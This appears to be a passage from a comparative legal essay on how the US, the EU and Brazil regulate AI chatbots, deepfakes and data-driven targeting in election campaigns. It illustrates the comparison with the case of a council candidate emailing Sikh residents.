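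Data rules can also be vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Vermont restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed, because drug companies used them to tailor their sales pitches. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because it singled out marketing while leaving other uses of the same records alone. A law that barred only political campaigns from using data about people's religion would have a similar weakness, so a privacy law that applied to nearly everyone would be easier to defend.

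The American Association of Political Consultants, whose members wanted to make automated political calls, challenged the robocall rules. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down an exception for calls collecting government debts, because it favoured one kind of message, but left the general restriction in place. Rules on how messages are delivered are safest from such challenges when they apply to all messages equally.

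Governments have more freedom to restrict political expression in Europe. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects this expression but permits restrictions that are necessary and proportionate. The EU bases its targeting rules on its power to protect personal data.

### Brazil

Brazil's highest electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, amended its campaign rules in 2024 to cover AI. The rules, *Resolução nº 23.610* (2019), require campaigns to label synthetic images, audio and video and to name the technology used. They also ban deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown agreed to them. A candidate who breaks that ban can lose their registration or seat.

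A campaign chatbot that talks to voters must also disclose that it is an AI, and it may not pretend to be the candidate or any other real person. Some people in the US industry fear that AI texting agents will answer in a candidate's voice, which would break this rule even if every answer was accurate.

Campaigns must respect the purpose for which personal data was originally collected. *Propaganda eleitoral na Internet* (2024), a guide to the rules, adds that profiling people with sensitive data to target electoral advertising requires their specific consent. LGPD Brasil's *Guia de Eleicoes* (2022) includes selling email lists to candidates among the prohibited practices.

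Brazil has a general ban on campaign advertising that uses methods designed to artificially create emotional states in public opinion. The ban is broader than the AI Act's because it doesn't require proof of harm. Since almost any effective campaign film tries to stir emotion, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral warns against reading the rule in a way that obstructs campaigning or political criticism.

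The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) directly regulates chatbots' answers. Since March 2026, AI providers may not rank or recommend candidates, express an electoral preference, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, even if the user asks. Another new rule bans fresh synthetic content showing candidates or public figures from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even if it is labelled.

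The court probably did not mean the ban on favouring anyone to stop a chatbot from drafting a leaflet for a candidate, though a literal reading might. The judge who drafted the rule said it was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. The same resolution also forbids AI providers from producing electoral advertising that amounts to political violence against women, which would hardly be necessary if all campaign writing were already illegal.

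### A truthful email to a religious minority

Suppose a candidate for a town council has promised to buy Punjabi books for the library, and her campaign wants Sikh residents to know. It asks a chatbot for a short, accurate message. It then buys a list of email addresses from a data broker, which has guessed people's religion from their surnames, and sends the message to everyone marked as Sikh. These are the main rules on each step:

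| Step | European Union | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the list | Forbids using it for online targeting | Usually allows it, but some states restrict the sale | Forbids the sale |
| Select people by religion | Forbids it for online advertising | Allows it | Requires specific consent |
| Have a chatbot write the message | Allows it | Allows it | Probably allows it |
| Email the message | Forbids targeting recipients this way | Allows it | Requires lawful use of their data |

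The campaign breaks EU law in two ways, by using data it did not collect and by profiling people by religion. This holds even though the message is true and some of the recipients aren't Sikh. The AI Act adds little. Its preamble mentions religious minorities among the groups that may be open to exploitation, but accurate news about library books neither impairs anyone's decision nor harms them. Under the draft guidelines, a chatbot that only drafts the message isn't high-risk.

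In the United States, the email would usually be legal at every step. Laws on deepfakes and commercial deception don't apply to a true political message, and the robocall rules don't apply to email. The most likely obstacle is a state privacy law that restricts the data broker. Maryland, for example, bans businesses covered by its law from selling data about religious beliefs.

Small changes to the case change which laws apply. If the campaign pasted a general list into the chatbot and asked it to pick out Sikh surnames, the chatbot would be doing the profiling, and the EU's data rules would apply to that request. If the campaign sent paper letters, the rules on online targeting would not apply, but the EU's general data-protection law would still normally require explicit consent or another specific legal ground for using data about religion. If the US campaign called people's mobile phones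 and had an AI voice read the message, it would need their consent.

The campaign could also avoid using personal data by advertising in a Sikh newspaper or handing out leaflets near a temple. The data rules would then not apply, even though the same chatbot might have written the same words for the same readers. This loophole is limited, because nobody has compiled a file on the readers' religion and anyone who picks up the newspaper can see what the candidate is promising.

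### Regulating data and delivery instead of text

The Sikh voters' case shows the main reason to regulate data. The message itself is harmless, and the campaign could post it on a public noticeboard. The objection is to a broker guessing people's religion and a stranger using the guess. A rule on text could prevent this only by forbidding the message.

Data and delivery are also easier to supervise, because brokers keep invoices, and advertising platforms and phone companies keep records of what they carried. A rule for chatbot companies, like a company's own ban, would be easy to get around. A rule on data or delivery can also treat all opinions alike, which makes the government less likely to use it against its opponents.

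One reply is that rules on data can still suppress speech. After Google and Meta stopped taking political advertisements in the EU, small campaigns lost a cheap way to reach people, including campaigns that had never wanted to target anyone. A simpler law might have avoided this, such as one that let platforms run untargeted political advertisements with only a basic label. But any law that makes political advertising expensive to handle gives platforms a reason to drop it.

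Rules on personal data are harder to apply to live conversation, because voters may reveal their religion to a chatbot without being asked. A consent form at the start would do little for someone who doesn't know the chatbot's goal. For chatbots, it makes more sense to regulate behavior, by requiring them to disclose their goal or banning them from impersonating the candidate. Brazil's rule on impersonation does this without restricting what a campaign may write in a leaflet.

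Covert operators are also unlikely to obey data laws. A chatbot developer, not a data-protection authority, reported the Malaysian platform. This is a reason for lawmakers to require developers to look for large operations, but a weaker reason to make them refuse single messages, because a developer learns nothing about the list from a request for a note about Punjabi books.
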